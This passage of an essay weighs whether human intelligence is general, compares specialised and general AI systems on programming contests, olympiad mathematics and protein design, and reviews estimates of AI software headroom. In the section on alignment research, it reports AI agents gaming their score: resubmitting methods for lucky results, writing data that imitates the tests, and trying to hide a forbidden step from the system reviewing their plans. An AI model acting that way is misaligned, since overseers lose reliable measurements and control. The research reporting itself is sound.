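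A stronger objection to the optimistic view, which Pinker concedes, is that people don't reason much like scientists without teaching. They think a thrown ball carries a force that gradually runs out, as medieval scholars did, and that each species has a hidden essence. In most times and places, their exact arithmetic has stopped at "one, two, many". A chemistry student has to stop thinking of a substance as having an essence and start picturing microscopic objects joined together. People can evidently make this change, so their learning is general enough for chemistry. But much of a scientific education goes into undoing assumptions that served foragers well.

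### Trackers and children

Louis Liebenberg, a South African who spent years with trackers in the Kalahari, argued in 1990 that hunting had already required scientific reasoning. A tracker can follow prints on soft sand, but the trail disappears on hard ground, so the tracker has to form a hypothesis about what the animal was doing, predict where it went, and look there for signs. If there are none, the hypothesis was wrong. Liebenberg compares this to physics, where scientists also explain visible signs by something they can't see.

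Good trackers are extremely accurate. In a test in Namibia published in 1997, Ju/'hoan hunters interpreted tracks of animals whose movements researchers already knew, and were right in about 98 percent of 569 cases. That shows skill, but not necessarily hypothesis testing, because experts can also reach the right answer by recognising a familiar pattern. Even when trackers do test hypotheses, they have watched the animals all their lives and can check their answers on the ground within hours, while someone looking for a new law of physics has neither advantage.

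The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued since the 1990s that young children learn as scientists do, by forming theories about causes and testing them. In a 2014 study by Gopnik and her colleagues, children and university students watched a machine that lit up when the right objects were on it. In one version, it lit up only when two particular objects were on it together. Four- and five-year-olds were more likely than the students to work this out and apply it to new objects. The students tended to assume that one object was enough, which is more often true of real machines. This fits the idea that people start out open to many possibilities and narrow them with experience.

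But toys like this involve only a few possible causes and show the result immediately. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn gave people messier problems, older children and many adults changed several things at once and interpreted the results to fit their existing beliefs. Boyd and colleagues add that children in small-scale societies seem to experiment little. They practise adult skills, often with toy versions of the tools. The older people they learn from discourage questions and rarely explain why a method works. Children may well be able to experiment without having depended on it for most of human history.

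### Cortex that changes its job

Writing is only about 5,000 years old and few people could read until recently, so selection can't have built a part of the brain for it. Yet readers of English and Chinese use almost the same small patch of cortex, low at the back of the left hemisphere. In 2010, Dehaene and his colleagues reported scans of 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, some of whom had never learned to read. The better people read, the more strongly this patch responded to written words. It changed even in those who had learned to read as adults, and in good readers it responded slightly less to faces.

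Reading is one of the best examples for people who think the brain is a general learner, but Dehaene draws a more limited conclusion. He thinks reading takes over a patch of cortex that already suited it, because the patch had always processed lines and the way they meet. Scripts also changed over the centuries until their letters had shapes that the patch handles easily. People struggle where the old function conflicts with the new one. Treating mirror images as the same thing helps people recognize an animal from either side, but it also leads children who have just learned their letters to confuse b with d. Mathematicians can choose notation that is easy to see, but they can't change the mathematics itself to make it easier for a primate brain.

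More drastic changes occur in people who are born blind. Their visual cortex responds to speech and Braille, and in a 2016 study it became more active as arithmetic problems got harder. It also seems to help them read Braille, since they make mistakes when magnetic pulses briefly disrupt it. Researchers have also redirected nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Both findings suggest that different parts of the cortex can run much the same learning process on whatever signals reach them.

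The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that many famous cases of this kind show less change than they seem to. The visual cortex of sighted people also responds weakly to sound and touch, so blindness may strengthen existing connections, and they doubt that the region takes on a new function. Early experience also matters, since people who lose their sight as adults show much less of this reuse. Even if the region does take on a new function, the experiments show how many jobs the same tissue can learn, not how efficiently it learns them.

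### Specialised mechanisms

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long argued that a general learner would survive poorly. Broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones, so an animal that used the same method for mating, feeding and fighting would lose to one with a purpose-built mechanism for each. Boyd and colleagues quote them as saying that an evolved mind would likely have "either general ineptitude or narrow competences". An animal also can't learn much of what it needs to know in time. For example, it can't find out by trial and error which relatives it should avoid mating with.

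Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from the four-card puzzle about checking a rule, which most people fail when they work alone. About two-thirds or more succeed when the rule describes a bargain, such as having to meet a requirement to take a benefit, and the task is to catch cheats. Cosmides and Tooby infer that selection gave people a mechanism for detecting cheats, which wouldn't help with other problems that have the same logic.

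Critics reply that the two versions differ in more than their subject. A rule about what people must do isn't logically the same as a claim about what is true. In 1995, Dan Sperber and others also found that people scored highly on puzzles that weren't about cheating when it was more obvious which cards mattered. Context still affects how well people reason, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they use one method that works equally well for everything.

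Cosmides and Tooby accept that people are unusually flexible, and they credit only humans with "improvisational intelligence", the ability to use cause and effect to solve problems their ancestors never met. They therefore disagree with supporters of general learning mostly about how this flexibility works. If it comes from many specialised mechanisms working together, a subject that none of them fits, such as higher algebra, could be unusually hard to learn.

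### Culture and the copying of others

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich object for a different reason. They argue that people succeed because they learn from each other, and that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Pinker's side accepts that learning from others matters, but treats it as a way to spread clever individuals' discoveries with less effort. Boyd and colleagues use a surprising result from evolutionary models to argue that this can't be the whole explanation.

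An example with invented numbers shows how the result arises. Suppose the right behaviour adds 10 units of fitness and working it out uses up 4, so someone who learns alone ends up with 6. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and makes all older behaviour worthless. The first few imitators copy people who learned for themselves, so they are right 90 percent of the time and average 9 units. Imitation therefore spreads, but imitators increasingly copy other imitators, and more of them pick up outdated behaviour. When imitators make up five-sixths of the population, they are right only 60 percent of the time and average 6 units, the same as people who learn alone, so the population is no better off than before anyone copied.

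Copying raises average fitness only if it also helps the population produce better information. Boyd and colleagues describe how this can happen. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can start from someone else's good bow and improve it slightly, which is much easier than designing one from scratch. They can also copy whoever is most successful, without knowing which of that person's habits explains the success.

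In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships off King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. His men had a large library and three years' supply of food, but they all died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived.

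Knowledge can also disappear from people who need it. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks and bows. They remembered both but went without them for about 40 years, until visitors from Baffin Island taught the group to make them again.

The failures show that individual reasoning can't quickly replace an inherited technology, but reasoning may still have contributed a lot to building it. Boyd and colleagues' own account of how Greenlanders learned to shoot from kayaks includes both reasoning and luck. The hunter Jens Reimer wanted to stop his kayak from turning when he put down his paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line, then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder, but neither worked well. Younger hunters made cruder versions of the plate, hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment,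 and found that they kept the boat steady.

In puzzle-box experiments, an adult opens the box using some plainly unnecessary steps. Children copy all of these steps, while chimpanzees skip them and still get the reward. This supports the idea that selection favoured more trust in inherited methods than is good for research. In the models of Boyd and colleagues, selection makes people rely on others most when a problem is too hard to solve from the evidence they have. Research consists largely of such problems, but researchers have nobody to copy.

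*The origins of human cumulative culture* proposes that advanced cognitive abilities evolved because selection favored passing on knowledge efficiently, which would make them more a consequence of culture than a cause of it. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes a related approach to explaining reading and mathematics. In this approach, an ape much like a chimpanzee needs only small changes to attention, working memory, self-control and tolerance of others. People then build surroundings that do much of the teaching.

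If human success came mostly from culture, it is weaker evidence of powerful individual reasoning. The brain may still be well suited to research, because scientists also spend their lives learning from others and making small changes to what they inherit. Selection for the ability to learn from others would help a physics student through most of a degree, but not beyond what the textbooks cover.

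### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence should be called general. Yann LeCun, then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that people are highly specialised and that their sense of being general is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people are good at what they evolved to do and can't perceive the problems they can't handle.

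Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means doing well in every environment a computer could simulate, which no finite system can do. Hassabis used "general" to mean only that a brain with unlimited resources could learn anything computable. He accepted that any real system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. LeCun had pointed to how badly people play chess, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

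Aircraft are the better of his examples because people invent games to suit themselves but had no choice about the laws of aerodynamics. His definition is too easy to meet to be of much use here. A clerk with unlimited paper and patience would meet it, since he could carry out any computation by following written instructions, and so would a learner that needed a million years to master calculus.

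In February 2026 LeCun, Judah Goldfeder and two colleagues set out the opposing case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They suggest judging a system by how quickly it learns new and useful skills. This measure is close to training efficiency, so it suits the question of headroom better than either side's remarks about chess. Their argument for specialisation is less convincing. They say that finite energy divided among infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, so a specialist should outperform a generalist.

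That would follow if every task needed its own machinery, but shared abilities shrink the gain from specialising, as in the earlier budget model. If 80 percent of a brain's energy goes to machinery that every task uses, a specialist has at most 1.25 times as much energy for its one task as a generalist has. Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues acknowledge that related tasks can help each other, but they also note that tasks trained together sometimes interfere, so sharing can have drawbacks that this calculation leaves out.

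### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides mention the no-free-lunch theorem, which sounds as if it rules out general learners altogether. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and in 1997 he and William Macready proved one for search. The version for learning applies to a finite set of inputs X and a finite set of K possible labels. Some unknown function f gives each input its label. A learner sees the correct labels for a fixed set of inputs and has to predict the rest. Let E(A, f) be the share of the unseen inputs that learner A is expected to get wrong. If F is the set of all possible functions, then for every learner A

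(1/|F|) Σ E(A, f) = 1 − 1/K

where the sum runs over every f in F. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner does exactly as well as guessing.

The proof starts by grouping together all the functions that give the same labels to the training inputs. The learner gets the same data for every function in a group, so it makes the same predictions for all of them. For any unseen input, each of the K labels is correct for exactly 1/K of the functions in the group, so any prediction is right for 1/K of them.

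Suppose a forager has tasted eight of ten kinds of berry, each either safe or poisonous, and the two left are red. Those two could both be safe, both be poisonous, or be one of each in either order. If the forager predicts that both are poisonous because the last five red kinds were, they will be right about one of the two on average across these four possibilities. Predicting that both are safe because the last five were poisonous gives the same average.

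The version for search concerns methods that look for the best of a finite set of candidates and never test one twice. Averaged over all possible ways of scoring the candidates, any two such methods are equally likely to produce any given list of scores after the same number of tests.

Both results give every function equal weight, and almost every function has no pattern. A problem with 20 yes-or-no features has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible inputs, and so 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to label them. Computer programs shorter than 1,000 bits could produce fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these labelings. For nearly all the others, no rule is much shorter than a complete list of the answers, and a learner can't infer the remaining labels from those it has seen. Nobody could learn which berries are poisonous in such a world. Natural selection, which is also a kind of search, would do no better than picking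 designs at random.

The world is extremely unusual among those possibilities. Things of the same kind tend to behave alike, causes mostly act on what is near them, small changes usually have small effects, and large things consist of smaller parts. These regularities hold for planets and molecules as well as for spears and berries, because the same physical laws govern all of them. A learner that expects them will do better at both foraging and physics, and will do worse only on functions that neither foragers nor physicists ever meet. The same reply applies to the point by Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues that people can handle only a minute fraction of possible functions, since nearly all the others are of no interest to anyone.

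The theorem does support a weaker version of LeCun's claim. A learner can beat guessing only if its assumptions match its problems, so a brain that learns quickly must contain assumptions, and evolution fitted them to ancestral life. How much these assumptions overlap with the best ones for research is an empirical question, and the overlap can't be calculated from the theorem. Since Hassabis accepts some specialisation and LeCun accepts that people can learn a great deal, they disagree mostly about how large the overlap is.

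### What a general learner can still lack

A general learner performs evenly across subjects, but it can be poor at all of them. If the optimists are right that the brain learns about group theory as well as it learns about antelopes, selection for the wrong target would have done little direct harm. Even then, the brain could need ten times as many examples as necessary in every subject.

Better learning takes energy and tissue, so selection may have stopped well short of the best possible learner. Wild flies and wasps, for example, had unused genetic variation for better learning. This reasoning applies whatever an animal is learning about, so a machine could still learn far more efficiently than the brain even if selection rewarded general learning. Anyone who argues from human generality that there is little room for improvement needs separate evidence that the brain's general method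 is a good one.

Accuracy is also worth different amounts in foraging and research, even if both use the same ability. Suppose a learner's judgements improve from 90 to 95 percent correct. A forager making separate decisions about where to look for food gets about 6 percent more of them right. In a proof where 20 steps must all be correct, the chance of success rises from 12 to 36 percent. Mathematicians check their work, so the real difference would be smaller, but the improvement would still be worth much more to them than to the forager. If the improvement also required 10 percent more food to run the brain, selection could easily have failed to favour it.

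## What AI systems trained on research show

Unlike natural selection, AI developers can reward a system for writing correct programs or proving theorems, whether or not those skills would help an animal survive. If the brain is much worse at research because it evolved for reproduction, we might expect a system trained for one research-like task to do much better at it than a broadly trained one. The argument for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* also implies such an advantage. Developers have applied both kinds of system to programming contests, olympiad mathematics and protein design, and the specialised systems' advantage is smaller than that argument suggests.

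### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six programming problems over two days, with five hours each day. Students may submit up to 50 programs per problem. A computer runs each one on hidden tests, and the maximum score is 600.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a contest specialist, o1-ioi, with two general reasoning models, o1 and the later o3. To make o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems. Engineers then added a procedure for choosing which of its thousands of candidate programs to submit. o3 had no such procedure.

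On Codeforces, a contest website with chess-style ratings, o1 reached 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the engineers' selection procedure raised it to 2214. But o3 reached 2724. At the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points and would have needed far more than 50 submissions per problem to win a gold medal. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems with the 50-submission limit, and it scored 396, above the gold threshold of about 360. o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one. This check did some of what the engineers' procedure did.

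At the IOI, o3 and o1-ioi had the same problems and submission limit, but o3 had much more training, so the result doesn't show that specialising was a mistake. The comparison between o1 and o1-ioi is fairer. Specialising helped there, though the selection procedure added three times as many rating points as the training did.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested the same models before and after specialisation. They trained a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano, and a large one, Nemotron-3-Ultra, to imitate solutions to old contest problems written by a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They then trained the small model further by rewarding correct programs. The table gives the percentage of points or problems each model got with a single attempt at the 2025 IOI, the 2025 finals of the university contest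 ICPC, and a collection of olympiad-level problems called LiveCodeBench Pro.

| Model | IOI | ICPC | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, before | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Specialising more than doubled the small model's scores but added only two to five percentage points to the large one's, partly because the large model got less of the training. GLM-5.2, which had none of this training, still beat both specialised models on every test. When Ficek and colleagues trained Ultra on solutions by GLM-5.2, Ultra's IOI score rose to 59.4 percent, still below GLM-5.2's. Much of the improvement from specialising therefore seems to have come from copying better models.

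### Olympiad mathematics and protein design

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two purpose-built programs in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have nine hours for the whole contest.

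A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Purpose-built provers did about as well in 2025. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five problems, with proofs written in Lean, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four during the contest and a fifth afterwards. The 2025 systems faced the same problems but differed in computing power and training. Google had also given its model a collection of good olympiad solutions, so the model was partly a specialist.

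The evidence on protein design is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general models can design proteins using only reasoning and code. In a laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their target. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), compares this with 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model from 2023.

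The two laboratory tests had only three targets in common. According to the breakdown in oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 26 of the 35 successes came from the two targets that weren't shared, so the two success rates can't show which model is better.

On a computer benchmark for designing a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 percent, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did much better than the specialised program DiffDock-L at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, with 93 percent against 50. But OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised some of the benchmark answers. Specialised programs have also improved. 张 (2026) reports in *生成式AI能从原子层面设计蛋白质* that RFdiffusion3 produced better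 designs than RFdiffusion2 for 37 of 41 enzyme sites.

In all three fields, general systems have matched or beaten at least some specialists, usually older ones. This gives some support to the idea that a good general learner loses little when applied to research. However, these specialists and generalists mostly use the same learning rule, gradient descent, and differ in what they are trained on. The mismatch between brain evolution and research concerns the learning algorithm itself, and none of these comparisons tested algorithms designed for different purposes.

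### How reinforcement on checkable answers works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results instead of giving it solutions to copy. It suits programs and formal proofs because a computer can check them. The version that Ficek and colleagues used works as follows.

1. The model attempts each problem 16 times.
2. A computer runs each program. The reward r is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
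3. The computer compares each reward with the average for the 16 attempts, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps of attempts with a positive A, and less likely to repeat the steps of those with a negative A.

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, A is zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time will succeed at least once in 81 percent of groups of 16. At a 1 percent success rate, that falls to 15 percent of groups, so the model learns very slowly from problems far beyond its current ability.

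The reward also contains little information. An attempt can run to 255,000 tokens, but the model receives only a 0 or a 1 at the end. A student whose program fails can look for the faulty step and remember the lesson. Ficek and colleagues think the limited information in the reward is one reason reinforcement learning added little in their experiment. It raised the small model's IOI score from 46.7 to 48.5 percent, after imitation had produced most of the improvement. OpenAI got much more out of reinforcement learning by using far more computation. An algorithm that could work out which steps had caused a failure might learn much faster than either company's, although that wouldn't tell us how it compared with the brain.

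### Whether the gains carry over

OpenAI's reasoning models also became better at everyday software work. On 500 real problems from software projects, o3 solved 22.8 percentage points more than o1. But tests determine whether the solutions are correct, so this shows improvement only on another checkable task. The extra training may also have included similar work.

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues trained the same language model in two ways, using only mathematics problems. Reinforcing correct answers also improved the model's performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. This gives some support to the idea that practice on checkable problems improves general ability, although most of the tests in this study also had answer keys.

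Another study from that year suggests a limit. Yang Yue and colleagues gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement did better on a single attempt than the models they started from, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem only once in 50 attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so the original models may already have had most of the ability, and training mainly made them use it more reliably. If so, this kind of training can't give a model good judgement about research unless the model already has some. The models in the study were fairly small, so the conclusion may not apply to the systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026.

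Some research tasks have no checker, such as choosing a question, deciding whether a plan is worth months of work, and noticing that a surprising result matters. In August 2026, AI safety researchers tested AI on work with and without a checker and got very different results.

### Alignment research with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to improve the behaviour of small language models. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already had tests for, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them out. Each trial took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could see one another's results.

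The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With two tests, closing 40 percent of the gap on one and 10 percent on the other gives √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20 percent. Closing none of the gap on one test gives zero, whatever the result on the other, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring the rest. A separate check rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability.

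The leading method for each of the ten failures also helped on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the comparison gives the agents an advantage. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it worked. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, and some of those scores were lucky. If all 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value. The agents also took several hours to overtake the best human idea, so they probably won by testing many methods rather than by starting with better ideas.

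The agents also sometimes pursued the score instead of the improvement it was supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 trials. In 26 of these, an agent submitted the same method again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests, or tried to hide a forbidden step from the system that reviewed their plans.

### Judging research without a score

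*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could recognise a good safety research proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then tested the models only on the 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt strongly about and had scored at least two points apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 percent of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for guessing.

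With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done only slightly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, because a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which side was right. The experts also agreed with each other much less before Baig and colleagues selected the clearest cases. Still, if practice on checkable tasks had made models much better at judging research, we would expect at least the best models to do clearly better than chance.

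The two safety studies differ both in whether the work had a score and in whether the AI could run experiments. The agents could try a method, measure it and try again, while the TASTE models had to choose without running anything. Human researchers would also do worse if they couldn't test their ideas, but the experts in TASTE couldn't run anything either, and they still agreed with one another more often than the models agreed with them.

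Other tests of research judgement have had mixed results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with papers from four areas of computer science. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but much worse at turning them into specific approaches. Experts thought the AI proposals were well presented but less likely to succeed. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found nearly the opposite in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model also beat a human expert baseline at designing experiments, on scored tasks.

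These conflicting results make it hard to name one missing ability, but models clearly do better at some parts of research than at others. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes a physics study in which GPT-6 Astra solved 98 percent of 50 unpublished research-level problems for less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Each problem had a definite answer, and somebody had already decided it was worth asking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

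AI systems therefore have an objective mismatch of their own, much as Ngo warned. Developers reward performance on graded tasks and hope that research ability improves too. As with brains, how much it improves depends on how closely it is related to what was rewarded. Solving a hard programming problem is presumably much closer to research than raising children is, so the mismatch should be smaller for AI. But rewarding an AI grader's opinion of research proposals would create another mismatch, between pleasing the grader and doing good research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra already seems very good at producing what such a grader would like, whether or not the user wanted it.

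### Data and computation behind the results

At the 2026 IOI, a contest version of the large Nemotron model scored 535 points, ahead of the best student's 498. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first AI system to beat every human contestant on an IOI problem set. The system had the same time limit as the students and no internet access, but it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips and could produce 1,800 candidate programs for each problem before choosing which 50 to submit. Each chip can perform more than 1e15 FLOP per second, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for a whole brain, so by that estimate the system had more computing power available than 700 students' brains.

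The small model's training is closer to a student's in the amount of computation used. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Nano on about 25 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 6 × 3e9 × 25e12, or 4.5e23 FLOP. An 18-year-old's brain, at 1e15 FLOP per second, has performed about 5.7e23 FLOP. After specialisation, and with 1,000 candidate programs per problem, the small model scored 468 points on the 2025 problems, above the gold threshold of 438.

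This comparison doesn't show that the small model's learning algorithm is about as good as a teenager's. The estimate for the brain could be 100 times too high or too low, and the calculation for the model leaves out the training of the larger model it imitated. The comparison also ignores how much data each learned from. The small model learned from 1.2 million worked solutions. If these were as long as the larger model's answers to the 2025 IOI problems, they came to about 145 billion tokens, more than 100 times what someone could read in 40 years at four hours a day. Students win gold medals after studying a tiny fraction of that.

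Superhuman results at research don't establish that machines learn more efficiently than brains, because a developer can make up for a poor learning algorithm with more examples, computation or attempts. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that machines can do some research better than people, but they don't show how little experience or computation that research requires.

### A comparison that would measure the mismatch

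A fair comparison between people and machines would use a subject that is new to both, such as an invented branch of mathematics or a simulated world with unfamiliar physical laws. Both would get the same introduction and number of experiments, then try to discover and prove things they had not been told. Researchers would record how much each learner achieved after every hour of study and how much computation it used. They would have to report the machine's earlier training separately.

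If the machine reached the same ability with fewer examples and less computation, it would be the more efficient learner in that subject. If it needed fewer examples but much more computation, the verdict would depend on which of the two matters more. Even if the machine were clearly more efficient, we couldn't tell how much of its advantage came from a better target, since machines also differ from brains in speed, memory and materials.

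Researchers could measure how much the selection target matters by running two automated searches for a learning algorithm, with the same hardware, network size and number of candidates. One search would reward algorithms that quickly learn new research subjects. The other would reward algorithms that help simulated animals survive and reproduce in a varied world. Researchers would then train the winner of each search on a subject that neither search had used, with equal data and computation. If the survival algorithm needed three times as much computation to reach the same level, selecting for survival and reproduction instead of research would have made training a third as efficient.

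Chen and colleagues' agents have already done something similar on a very small scale by searching for training methods and keeping those that scored best. The resulting methods generalised when the agents had several different tests to improve on, but not when they had only one. So the choice of target can affect how widely a method works, but these methods only adjusted models that had already learned from trillions of words. A search that started from untrained networks would be more informative, though the effects of the same targets on small networks might not carry over to a learner as large as a brain.

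## How much headroom the mismatch adds

Nobody has run the two searches that would measure the objective mismatch, so any figure for it is an informed guess. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the most detailed set of guesses in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They ask how far AI software could improve once AI does all the research at an AI company. They count training data as well as learning algorithms as software, and use the brain as a marker on the way to the effective limits, beyond which better software can no longer raise performance on fixed hardware.

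### From the first automated researcher to the brain

The estimate starts with an AI system that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 copies of itself, each as capable as the researcher and thinking 30 times as fast. Training this system is assumed to take 1e28 FLOP. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, so 30 years of human learning takes about 1e24 FLOP. If one FLOP does as much useful work in the machine as in the brain, training the system is 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

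These assumptions fit together reasonably well. A computer that performs 1e21 FLOP per second would take about four months to perform 1e28 FLOP, and could then run a million systems at 1e15 FLOP per second each. Replacing each of 1,000 researchers with 30 copies running at 30 times human speed would take the equivalent of 900,000 of these systems.

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden widen the gap to between 2 and 6 OOMs. Carlsmith's range for the brain would produce that spread even if the figure of 1e28 were exactly right, so the 2 to 6 OOM range is, if anything, too narrow. This gap measures how far AI would still be behind the brain, and the mismatch can add only to the distance beyond the brain.

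### Seven gains beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list three ways to improve on the data a person learns from and four ways to improve on the brain itself, and they guess a range for each.

| Possible gain | Range | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant learning | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
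| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of the differences between people | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between learners | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

Multiplying the low ends gives 10 × 3⁶, or 7,290, which is just under 4 OOMs. Multiplying the high ends gives 100,000 × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10, or 9e13, which is almost 14 OOMs.

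Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10 OOMs. They did not base the size of this cut, a factor of 10,000, on a calculation. An early version of the paper gave the raw total as 12 OOMs, until a reader added up the ranges and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but left the main results at 10, which increased the allowance for double counting from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument.

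Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs needed to reach the brain puts the limits 6 to 16 OOMs beyond the first automated researcher, with a median of 11. These figures describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training computation. Davidson and Houlden think there is probably much less room to reduce the computation needed to reach a given ability, since nobody could train a human-level system with the few operations GPT-4 needs for a single step.

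### The undertrained brain

The largest gain on the list comes from a rule for training language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of models and found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The rule is called Chinchilla, after one of those models. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses counts as a parameter, a brain should learn from 2e15 pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden assume that people take in one piece per second, which comes to 1e9 in 30 years. At that rate, taking in 2e15 pieces would take 63 million years.

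The DeepMind team also fitted a formula for a model's prediction error L:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With N at 1e14 and D at 1e9, the parameter term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.24. Nearly all the avoidable error comes from a shortage of data, and a larger brain would hardly reduce it.

The network that reaches the same error with the least training compute has about 250 million parameters and learns from about 8 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training takes 1.3e19 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times less than a human life. Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote code for this calculation for Davidson and Houlden, calculated a reduction of 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000 times.

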